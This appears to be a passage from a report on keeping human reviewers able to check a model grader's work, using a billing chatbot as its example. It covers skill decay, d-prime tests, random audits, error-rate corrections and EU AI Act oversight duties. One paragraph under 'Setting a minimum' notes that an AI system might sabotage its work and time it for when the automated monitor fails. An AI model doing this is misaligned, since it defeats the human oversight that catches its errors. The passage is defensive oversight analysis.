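An organization with many automated tasks cannot record all of them at once. Athow quotes Penttinen's advice to consider how likely it is that a tool will suddenly become unavailable, or that a change in the environment will alter which skills people need. It makes sense to start with tasks that only one or two people know how to do and where an error would do serious harm.

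### What the records cannot hold

The software at AccComp came with a clear manual and explanations of its calculations, but the accountants took little interest in how it worked until they had to do the work themselves. The manual then helped them recover, though it had not kept them in practice. A company should therefore expect its records to shorten a recovery, but not to replace practice.

Records can also be too far removed from the work. Asatiani and colleagues describe a Nordic telecommunications company that collected rulebooks, algorithms and process designs from its automation projects in a central repository so that teams elsewhere could reuse them. But much of the material did not fit what local teams needed, and the teams had little contact with the people who ran the repository. The same could happen to a file of billing disputes if its author never talks to the reviewers who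 will use it.

Some knowledge is difficult to put into words. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish between knowing facts about a task and knowing how to do it, and found that competence in fixed-asset accounting came mainly from practical experience. A billing reviewer can learn from a written record to watch for invented discount codes, but not how to check 100 answers in a day or sense that an answer is slightly off before knowing why. Experienced reviewers may not be aware of some of their habits, such as glancing at the customer's country first, so a colleague who watches them work may learn things that an interview would miss.

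The records also stop growing when people stop deciding cases. When a model grader decides a doubtful refund alone, nobody learns that the rule was unclear. After a few years, the company could have a thorough record of disputes, all about products it no longer sells. To keep the record up to date, the company has to let people decide some of the new cases.

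## How much human checking ability to keep

People who still decide cases by hand cost money, and they may make worse decisions than the model grader would. An organization therefore has to decide whether to keep a reserve of people who can check cases when the grader fails before it decides how large that reserve should be.

### The case against keeping people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. Such policies can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security about a flawed algorithm. Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would have to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight.

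Adding people can also make a good automated grader's results worse. Margondai and colleagues describe an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one study of diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Most of the 106 experiments used simpler systems than today's language models. AI now outperforms people more often, so the case against having people second-guess every verdict is probably stronger.

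But these experiments tested people alongside an AI that was running. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish handover, in which people take over from a failed system, from the harder tasks of spotting its errors and outperforming it as a team. Reserve reviewers are there for handover. If the billing grader is down, the company should compare a reviewer who catches half of the bad answers with whatever protection it has left, which may be none.

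Green's objection still applies to an untested reserve of human checkers. A company that names five people as its fallback but never checks what they can catch without the grader has the same false sense of security as the agencies in the survey.

### What could replace a human reserve

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, present a method for deciding how much checking ability to keep. They accept that an organization may need to keep little or none, for example if it has a second checker or can delay its decisions, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time.

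A second model grader can take over at once and handle any volume, but it helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If each grader misses 10 percent of bad answers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent will get past both. If both work from the same outdated refund terms, they might miss the same 8 percent, and the second would add little. The company can measure this overlap by running both on cases whose correct answers someone has settled independently and counting the errors that both miss. It should compare its human reviewers with the first grader in the same way, since they may also be relying on the outdated terms.

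When automated checking fails, an organization can delay decisions that aren't urgent. The billing company could hold its chatbot's answers for a few hours until the grader is working again. After a full day, though, 20,000 answers would be waiting, and the five remaining reviewers, who together can check 600 a day, would need more than 33 working days to clear them. At that point the company would do better to suspend the chatbot and give customers a phone number, which would require staff to take the calls.

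Delaying decisions or suspending a service isn't safe everywhere. When a platform delays decisions about self-injury posts, the posts stay up, and a hospital can't suspend cancer screening for long without missing cancers. Organizations most need to keep people who can do the checking where waiting does harm and no independent second checker exists.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For some uses, the law will determine whether an organization needs people to oversee its AI. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (consolidated version, European Commission's *Article 14* page), developers must build AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as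 face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Article 26 covers organizations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use.

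Neither article applies yet, because amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them. According to the new text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include grading exams and screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can also limit the Article 14 duties for some products if other EU laws protect people at least as well.

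Gan and Gan note that the Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't specify how they stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify that they'd be competent if the AI were unavailable. This gap matters for organizations that want to take work back. Margondai and colleagues suggest that regulators write competence requirements as measurable standards, such as a minimum detection rate. Many model graders, probably including one that checks a chatbot's answers about refunds, will fall outside the high-risk rules anyway, so most organizations will have to set their own standard.

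### Choosing what to test

In Gan and Gan's method, the organization first chooses a particular kind of error and decides how quickly people must catch it when the grader is gone, and with what information. The task should be specific enough to test, such as "flag answers that promise a refund the contract excludes, within five minutes, using only the contract and the answer," rather than "review billing answers."

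An organization can have enough reviewers overall but too few for one part of the work. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9 percent, so each had an average of 14.1 submissions, up from 11.6. An organization that needs people both to find errors and to settle disputes about them should test each ability separately.

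The test cases have to be new to the reviewers, and their correct answers must be known. When real errors are too rare, the organization can plant some. The cases should also resemble the ones reviewers would face after a failure. If the grader is likely to fail because customers have started asking about a new product, a test that covers only old products will overstate what the reserve can do.

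### Measuring how well people separate bad cases from good

Gan and Gan measure a reviewer's skill with d′ (d-prime), a standard measure from psychology that uses both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of bad cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases flagged by mistake. The hit rate alone is not enough to judge skill, because a reviewer who flagged every case would catch every error.

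d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(5%) is about −1.645. The table shows d′ for four hypothetical reviewers.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags answers at random | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Flags anything slightly odd | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
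| Flags only clear problems | 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| Flags clear problems and some subtle ones | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |

The second reviewer catches the most errors but also delays almost a third of the good answers. The third and fourth are better at telling bad answers from good ones, and would catch more errors than the second if they raised false alarms as often.

The measure is based on a simple model in which each answer looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Bad answers tend to look more suspicious than good ones, but the bell curves of suspicion for the two groups overlap, and d′ is the distance between their centres. The reviewer flags any answer whose suspiciousness is above some threshold. Moving the threshold changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d′.

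### Separating the reviewers' skill from the grader's help

When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. An organization can therefore measure what the grader adds by testing the same people with and without it, then subtracting the squared d′ without the grader from the squared d′ with it. The table uses one of Gan and Gan's simulated organizations, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent throughout.

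| Who checks | d′ | d′ squared | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no training in the task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Trained reviewers alone | 1.645 | 2.71 | 50% |
| Grader alone | 2.50 | 6.25 | 80% |
| Trained reviewers with the grader | 2.99 | 8.96 | 91% |

The reviewers score 2.71 on their own. Untrained people would score 0.25, so the reviewers' training and experience contribute 2.46, which Gan and Gan use as the measure of skill. With the grader, the reviewers score 8.96. The grader therefore adds 6.25, exactly what it scores alone, so these reviewers make full use of it.

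Real teams often fall short of this. Suppose reviewers using the grader caught only 80 percent of errors, the same as the grader alone. Their squared d′ would be about 6.2, and the grader would appear to add only 3.5 instead of 6.25. Either the reviewers miss much the same errors as the grader, or they see its approval and stop looking. Hiding the grader's verdict would fix only the second problem. Some shortfall is also normal if the grader reports only "pass" or "fail", since people learn less from that than from a score.

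The organization should keep scoring the grader alone on new cases from current work. If the grader's d′ falls, it may have started to fail silently, perhaps because customers now ask about topics that are new to it. Without this check, the organization might learn of the failure only from complaints.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with 100 bad and 100 good answers takes one reviewer ten hours at three minutes an answer. For reviewers like those in the table, it would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. If a reviewer's measured d′ is 1.645, the share of errors they would catch at a 5 percent false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 32 to 68 percent.

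Most of this uncertainty comes from the good answers. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, only about five of the 100 will be wrongly flagged, and two more or fewer would change the result a lot. Raising the number of good answers to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16, and good answers are usually much easier to find than bad ones.

Even the smaller test can show that a team is far below its target. To catch 90 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate, reviewers would need a squared d′ of 8.56, over three times what the simulated team has. The test is much less useful for spotting gradual decline. In the simulation, skill fades by 15 percent per period without practice or training, so the team's squared d′ would fall by 0.37 in the first period. To have a good chance of detecting that loss, the company would need roughly 7,000 bad and 7,000 good answers in each of two tests. After five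 such periods, the loss would be much larger, and about 400 of each would be enough. It therefore makes sense to test the team at longer intervals or pool the results of many reviewers.

A company can also use repeated tests to estimate how fast skill fades, if it records how much practice and training each reviewer gets between them. For reviewers who have had almost none, dividing the later skill score by the earlier one estimates the share of skill they kept. Regression to the mean makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test in half and using the score on one half to adjust for luck in the other.

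### Why a better grader can leave a weaker reserve

With these units, Gan and Gan built a model of an organization that pays for practice and training, suffers harm when errors get through, and keeps the total cost as low as it can. They gave it graders of different quality. Each grader is unavailable 20 percent of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The table shows the results when a grader fails after working for a long time.

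| | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors caught while the grader works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest grader | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle grader | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best grader | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The best grader raises error detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works, but when it first fails, the people who relied on it catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 13 percent for people with no training. These figures come from a simulation in which Gan and Gan chose the costs and the rate of skill loss for illustration, so real organizations should not expect the same percentages.

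Human checking skill becomes less useful in normal operation as the grader improves. If a team with one unit of skill gained another, it would catch about 9 percentage points more errors with the weakest grader running, but only 0.2 points more with the best, because hardly any errors would be left to find. The extra unit would help the team catch 14 points more if the grader failed, but a working grader has only a 3 percent chance of failing in the next period. An organization that weighs these benefits against the effort of practice will let most of the skill go.

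The organization in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm from missed errors. Over the long run, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best grader, compared with 15.0 percent with the weakest. During failures, however, it misses 41.3 percent with the best grader, compared with 23.0 percent with the weakest.

Real organizations may keep even less skill than Gan and Gan's model predicts. AccComp's managers did not foresee what their accountants were forgetting. Many organizations also pass part of the harm on to customers or the public. In the model, when an organization with the middle grader bears only 30 percent of the harm, it keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46. When the grader first fails, it catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

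The length of each failure matters as well as the total downtime. A grader that is down for one random day in every five is unavailable for about as much of the year as one that fails for ten weeks straight, but the long failure gives people time to train and then use their new skill. In the model, people's first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much during a long-lasting failure as while the grader works. The company would not know which pattern to prepare for if its supplier promised only an overall availability of 80 percent.

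### What would change the result

Some graders could make human skill more valuable. For example, a grader might flag an unusual clause that only an experienced reviewer can interpret. Improving that grader would give the company a reason to keep more skilled people, which would reverse the result. To detect this, the company can check in its tests whether the grader adds more to the squared d′ of strong reviewers than to that of weak ones.

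The result can also reverse if the grader is weak and the organization tolerates a false alarm rate of less than about 2.3 percent. Detection is then so low that each extra piece of evidence makes the next more valuable. This no longer happens once the grader and untrained people together catch at least half of the errors. Most organizations that trust a grader to decide cases alone have presumably reached that level.

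In other situations, a better grader would do little damage to the reserve. Skill may barely fade without practice, or a short course may be enough to maintain it. And if people contribute nothing while the grader works, improving the grader can't reduce their contribution further. Their skill is then worth keeping only for when the grader fails, however good it is. This may describe organizations that already let the grader decide alone, so the model probably fits best where people and the grader still check the same cases.

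Gan and Gan say that existing evidence, including the Polish colonoscopy study, doesn't show whether the mechanism operates in practice. They propose a study in which many teams doing the same kind of work all eventually receive a grader, in random order. Researchers would test everyone, without the grader's help, before the rollout and repeatedly afterwards, and record how much each team practised. Since some teams would receive the grader much later than others, researchers could separate its effect from changes that affected everyone at the same time.

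They would also assign extra training to some teams at random. If those teams kept their skill while the others lost it, lack of practice would be the likely cause, and training would be a remedy. If nobody lost much skill despite practising less, the model would be wrong for that kind of work. The study would be expensive because it would need many test cases, but a large company introducing a grader one team at a time could run a version of it by choosing the order at random.

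### Setting a minimum

An organization that only minimizes its average costs may keep almost no human checking ability in reserve, which can be rational in the model. An organization that considers even rare failures unacceptable needs a minimum level of checking ability whenever the grader fails. Setting a minimum is practical because nobody has to estimate how often failures will happen, which may not be clear from the organization's own history.

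The minimum may also be affordable. Gan and Gan required their simulated organization to always keep enough skill to catch half of the errors without the grader. All versions started with 2.5 units of skill. With the middle grader, the total cost was 1.203 per period, and the requirement added nothing because the organization already kept enough skill. With the best grader, the requirement raised the cost from 0.701 to 0.807, which was still a third less than with the middle grader. On these made-up numbers, an organization should buy the better grader and spend part of the savings on keeping people in practice.

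A minimum level of human checking ability matters more if errors might be deliberate. AI safety researchers study how to monitor an AI system that might sabotage its work. Such a system could wait to do this until the automated monitor fails, when the organization with the best grader misses 78.5 percent of errors. A minimum protects against this timing because it must hold whenever the failure begins. It doesn't protect against kinds of sabotage that nobody tested for, or against more suspicious outputs than people have time to inspect.

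### Calculating the reserve

Suppose the billing company wants its reviewers to catch 50 percent of bad answers without the grader, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The reviewers need a d′ of 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. Squaring this gives 2.71, and subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people would have leaves 2.46 units of skill.

That is enough for the first month of a failure, but skill may continue to fade while the company trains people. Assume it falls by 10 percent a month, and that training started when the grader fails in January doesn't help until May. The company then needs 2.46 units of skill in April, after three months of losses, so it must start with:

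2.46 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 3.37

The table compares a company that starts with this amount and one that starts with only 2.46.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, starting from 3.37 | 3.37 | 3.03 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
| Errors caught | 60% | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| Skill, starting from 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 1.79 |
| Errors caught | 50% | 47% | 44% | 41% |

So to be sure of catching half the errors in April, the company needs reviewers who catch about 60 percent on the first day. A team that catches exactly 50 percent in a December test meets the target then, but will miss it from February onwards.

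The longer new reviewers take to become useful, the more checking ability the company must have at the start. If they took a year, the starting requirement would rise to 7.83 units, and the team would have to catch 88 percent of errors on the first day. For work that takes several years to learn, keeping such a large surplus of skill is unrealistic, so the company would need to train people continuously or rely on another form of protection.

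Training already under way reduces the requirement. If a course due to finish in time for March will add 0.5 units, the company can start with 2.75 instead of 3.37. It should count only training that will go ahead even if the failure disrupts everything else. The same applies to experienced new hires, while departures make the company lose skill faster. The requirement would also be lower if reviewers regained skill by checking cases during the failure. The Norwegian colonoscopy results don't rule this out, but a cautious company wouldn't count on it without testing its own staff.

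Another grader that keeps working can also supply part of the evidence. If it has a d′ of 1 and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', it contributes one unit. That lowers the skill needed in April from 2.46 to 1.46, so the company would have to start with 2.00 units.

These percentages apply only to answers that somebody reviews. If the company's five reviewers can check only a random 3 percent of the day's answers, and they catch 60 percent of the errors in them, they will find less than 2 percent of the day's errors. The company will also need more people, unless it can shrink the task, for example by letting the chatbot answer only simple questions until the grader returns.

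### Accepting more false alarms

During a failure, a company can also tell its reviewers to flag an answer at the slightest doubt. They will then catch more errors at the same skill level, so they need less skill to reach the company's target. The table shows how many units of skill reviewers need for different targets.

| Share of errors to catch | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
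|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 6.32 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

For the 50 percent target, accepting a false alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent reduces the skill needed by four-fifths. To allow for the same three months of decline, the company would have to start with about 0.63 units of skill instead of 3.37. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the same change would let the organization with the best grader catch 50.6 percent of errors when the grader first failed, instead of 21.5 percent.

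The reduction is smaller for strict targets. Catching 99 percent of errors still takes 9.8 units at the higher false-alarm rate, which is about four times the skill of the simulated team with the middle grader. An organization with this target will probably have to rely mostly on delay, suspension or a second checker.

The calculation leaves out the harm done by false alarms. Suppose the five reviewers have 2.46 units of skill and check 600 answers a day, of which 30 are bad. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they catch 15 bad answers and wrongly hold about 29 good ones. At 20 percent, they catch about 24 bad answers but wrongly hold 114 good ones. Catching those nine extra errors makes 85 more customers wait, which may be justified if the errors are illegal charges but not if they are clumsy sentences.

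YouTube faced a similar choice in 2020, when it removed more harmless videos because it was short of reviewers, though users could appeal. A company that plans to accept more false alarms should decide beforehand who will recheck flagged cases. Otherwise, the same few reviewers may spend their day reversing their own overly cautious decisions. The company should also have reviewers practise with the lower threshold, because some may become stricter than others when given the same instruction.

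## Reserve audits: a random share of decisions for people

In a reserve audit, an organization that uses a model grader sets aside a random share of decisions for the people it keeps in reserve to review fully. This lets them measure how often the grader is wrong while it is in use, and it keeps them in practice.

### Running the audit

The billing company could have a computer pick 50 of each day's 20,000 answers at random, whatever the grader's verdict on them. Reviewers then check these answers without seeing the verdicts. At three minutes an answer, this takes two and a half hours a day and produces 1,000 reviewed answers in 20 working days. The company should spread the sample over the whole day because errors often come in bursts, for instance after a software update, and 50 consecutive answers could all fall inside a burst or all miss it.

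Reviewers make mistakes too, so someone has to settle the doubtful cases. Suppose 1 percent of answers are bad, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the good ones. In 1,000 answers, they would flag about 56, of which only six would be bad. A senior colleague who rechecks those 56 can remove the false alarms. But the reviewers would miss four bad answers, so the colleague should also recheck a random share of the approved answers.

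The settled verdict decides the case, and the company corrects any wrong answer the customer has already received. The company then looks for the cause and searches past answers for the same mistake. Engineers can use the case to improve the grader, but they should test the improved version on newly drawn cases, since they fitted it to the old ones.

### What flagged and appealed cases leave out

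Auditing only the cases that the grader flagged or customers appealed, where errors seem likely, misses bad answers that the grader approved and no customer appealed. The table shows this for one day of answers, with a grader that flags 80 percent of bad answers and approves 97 percent of good ones.

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 623 | 577 | 1,200 |
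| Approved by the grader | 156 | 18,644 | 18,800 |
| Total | 779 | 19,221 | 20,000 |

If people rechecked all 1,200 flagged answers, they would find 577 false alarms and might conclude that the grader is too strict. They would miss all 156 bad answers it approved. A much worse grader, which caught 623 of 2,000 bad answers, could flag the same 1,200 answers.

Appeals can't replace random audits because people don't usually appeal mistakes that benefit them. A customer whom the chatbot wrongly promises a refund has no reason to complain until the company refuses to pay. Social media users appeal when the platform removes their posts, but someone whose abusive post stays up will not.

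To find what the grader misses, people have to read answers it approved. In this example, about one approved answer in 120 is bad, so reviewers would need to read about 550 to have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one bad answer.

### How many cases to draw

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n random audits find at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan audits of AI research. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the last applies the same formula to a lower error rate.

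| Share of decisions that are wrong | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

These numbers are correct only if auditors recognize every error. If they catch only 60 percent, an error rate of 5 percent looks like 3 percent, and they need 152 audits instead of 90.

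Estimating how often the grader is wrong takes more cases than finding one error. If reviewers find errors in 2 percent of 1,000 randomly drawn decisions, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. Halving the margin of error requires reviewing four times as many answers. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a company with two million answers a day needs about the same sample size as one with 20,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 4 percent, a company would need to review about 1,140 answers before the rise and as many after it.

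Even if reviewers find no errors in n cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. If they find none in 300 answers, the rate could still be 1 percent, which for the billing company would mean 200 bad answers a day.

The same limit applies to small groups within the sample. If 1 percent of answers concern old contracts, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. Even if all ten are correct, roughly a quarter of all answers about old contracts could be bad. The company can draw extra cases from this group, as long as it still weights the group at 1 percent when it calculates the overall rate.

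These margins also assume that the company fixes the sample size in advance. A manager who looks at the results every day and stops when they seem precise enough will be wrong more often than the stated 5 percent. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method that allows this kind of monitoring. The method also uses the model's judgments to help choose which cases people audit, so a limited number of human reviews gives a more precise estimate.

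### Correcting the grader's totals

The company knows that its grader flags 6 percent of answers, but this is not the share that is bad. The flagged answers include false alarms and leave out misses. If audits have shown that the grader flags 80 percent of bad answers (its sensitivity) and approves 97 percent of good ones (its specificity), then:

0.06 = 0.80 × true rate + 0.03 × (1 − true rate)

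Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 3.9 percent

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and long used for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the grader's measured error rates. In one of its examples, the grader recognizes 90 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of incorrect ones, and marks 30 percent of all answers as correct. About 200 human labels are then enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

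The correction requires a grader that flags a larger share of bad cases than of good ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. It becomes unstable when the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines. If the grader caught 40 percent of bad cases and approved 70 percent of good ones, the divisor (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) would be only 0.10. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share would then move the result by ten points.

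Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two sources. It starts from the human result and uses the grader to adjust for an unlucky sample. Suppose reviewers find that 22 of 500 random answers, or 4.4 percent, are bad. The grader flagged 7 percent of these 500 but only 6 percent of all answers, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad ones. The company subtracts part of the one-point difference:

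4.4 − 0.5 × (7 − 6) = 3.9 percent

The weight, here about 0.5, depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track the reviewers'. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, the weight would be zero and the company would use only the human result.

The table shows the margin of error for each method with the billing company's grader and 500 randomly drawn answers that people have reviewed.

| Method | Margin of error, percentage points |
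|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | ±1.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±1.3 |

In this case the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the grader. Almost all answers are good, so a small error in the measured specificity has a large effect on the result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two corrections in large samples. It also did better in their simulations.

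Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it can stay accurate when the share of bad answers has changed since the human review. Suppose the company reviewed its 500 answers in March, when 3.9 percent were bad, and by June the share has risen to 10 percent. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it now flags 10.7 percent of answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right rate of 10 percent, while prediction-powered inference with the March sample gives about 6.3 percent.

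But a grader's error rates may well change, particularly when it is failing. If the additional bad answers in June are of a new kind and the grader catches only 20 percent of them, it will flag about 7 percent of all answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives 5.2 percent, about half the true rate. A fresh random sample of 500 answers would contain about 50 bad ones and reveal the problem whichever method the company used.

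Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on one set of cases apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review at Nature-family journals, used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. None of the checked pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the researchers acknowledge that applying the rates to such pairs is plausible but untested.

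### What a grader saves in human labels

With prediction-powered inference, a grader reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. For the billing grader this fraction is 39 percent, so 500 human-reviewed answers combined with the grader's verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 820 human-reviewed answers alone.

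High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving in human labels, since a grader that catches no errors can still agree with reviewers almost all the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved this in general in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They also proved that when a grader is no more accurate at judging than the model it grades is at its task, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels. In their tests on two benchmarks, the savings usually stayed below that limit, except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one.

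This limit is a problem for organizations that use one model to check another of similar ability. It may not apply when checking is much easier than doing the task, such as when the grader only has to compare a refund period with a contract.

Measured savings are often much smaller than half. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested automatic metrics for comparing translation systems. On three datasets from 2022, the best metric saved between 9 and 16 percent of human labels. Newer graders may do better, and a small difference between two systems is harder to measure than the quality of one. The human sample was still necessary. With one language-model metric alone, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Adding human labels brought this close to 95 percent and gave narrower intervals than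 human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. With all seven, the Rogan–Gladen correction did no better than using the same human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, even a small model was accurate enough for the correction to help.

An organization can reduce the number of human judgments it needs a little further by recording how confident the grader is instead of only its yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) estimates a further reduction of 6 to 12 percent on one dataset, and of 0 to 6 percent on another, depending on the model.

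More automated verdicts cannot replace the human sample. *The RAT* (2026) used 200 human-labelled cases and a model that too often accepted bad results, and concluded that even large volumes of the model's labels could not replace a modest amount of human work. Extra models add little if they share the first one's mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a large panel was worth only a few independent votes.

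### Comprehension audits

A reserve audit checks decisions, but it doesn't show whether anyone still understands the system that makes them. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test this at AI companies.

Independent auditors choose pieces of work, such as experiments or changes to how the company trains its models. They pick some at random and others because they are important or seem to have had little review. The auditors study each piece before telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice, which leaves them little time to cram.

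In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what experts in the field understand. The auditors also look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it.

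The auditors then give one of these grades:

| Grade | When it applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Staff adequately explain every aspect examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a noncritical part | A manager must fix it by a deadline |
| Failure | Staff don't understand something important | The company pauses every release that depends on the work until they do |

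After repeated failures, the unit loses its authorization to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. If the meeting doesn't happen on time, work stops until it does. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know. When an expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the people who take over about two months to understand the system.

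Their evidence that understanding is at risk comes from the open-source projects described earlier, where human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by more than half since early 2024. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on almost three times as much code, comments per line would fall by about this much. The data may therefore reflect the same amount of attention spread over more code, which would still leave each line less well examined.

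Accounts that submitted changes in bulk received much less review. The study found 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. The share of their changes that another person formally reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 percent, although the decline was smaller among projects that were active throughout. Only 3 to 7 percent of their changes received comments on specific lines, compared with 20 to 26 percent for other contributors. The study identified these accounts by volume, so some may submit routine updates that need little discussion.

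Comprehension audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has practical experience with them and that the grading criteria need refinement, and they suggest a pilot without binding restrictions. A small programme would also reliably detect only widespread problems. With 17 random audits a quarter, a company would almost certainly find at least one failure if staff did not understand 25 percent of the work, but it would have only a 58 percent chance if the figure were 5 percent.

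The basic idea could work on a smaller scale elsewhere. If AccComp had asked its accountants every year to explain the figures in their tax reports, it might have discovered their loss of understanding before it withdrew the software. But people can understand a system well and still overlook its errors, so an organization would need reserve audits too.

### How audits decay

An audit that keeps finding no errors is an obvious thing to cut to save money. If the billing company reduces its monthly sample from 1,000 answers to 100 and finds no errors, as many as 3 percent of its answers, or 600 a day, could still be bad. Audits can also lapse because reviewers are needed elsewhere, as Facebook's estimates of violent content did in 2020.

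A sample can stay the same size while people label a smaller share of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 54 test cases for judging code quality. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. An organization should report how many of its reference labels come from people and how recent those labels are.

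Reviewers may also skip cases that take too long. Suppose they draw 1,000 answers, find 20 errors and skip 50 answers to complicated complaints. The error rate could be from 2 percent, if all 50 skipped answers were good, to 7 percent, if all were bad. The company should count the skipped cases and have somebody finish them, because the grader is probably weakest on the hardest cases.

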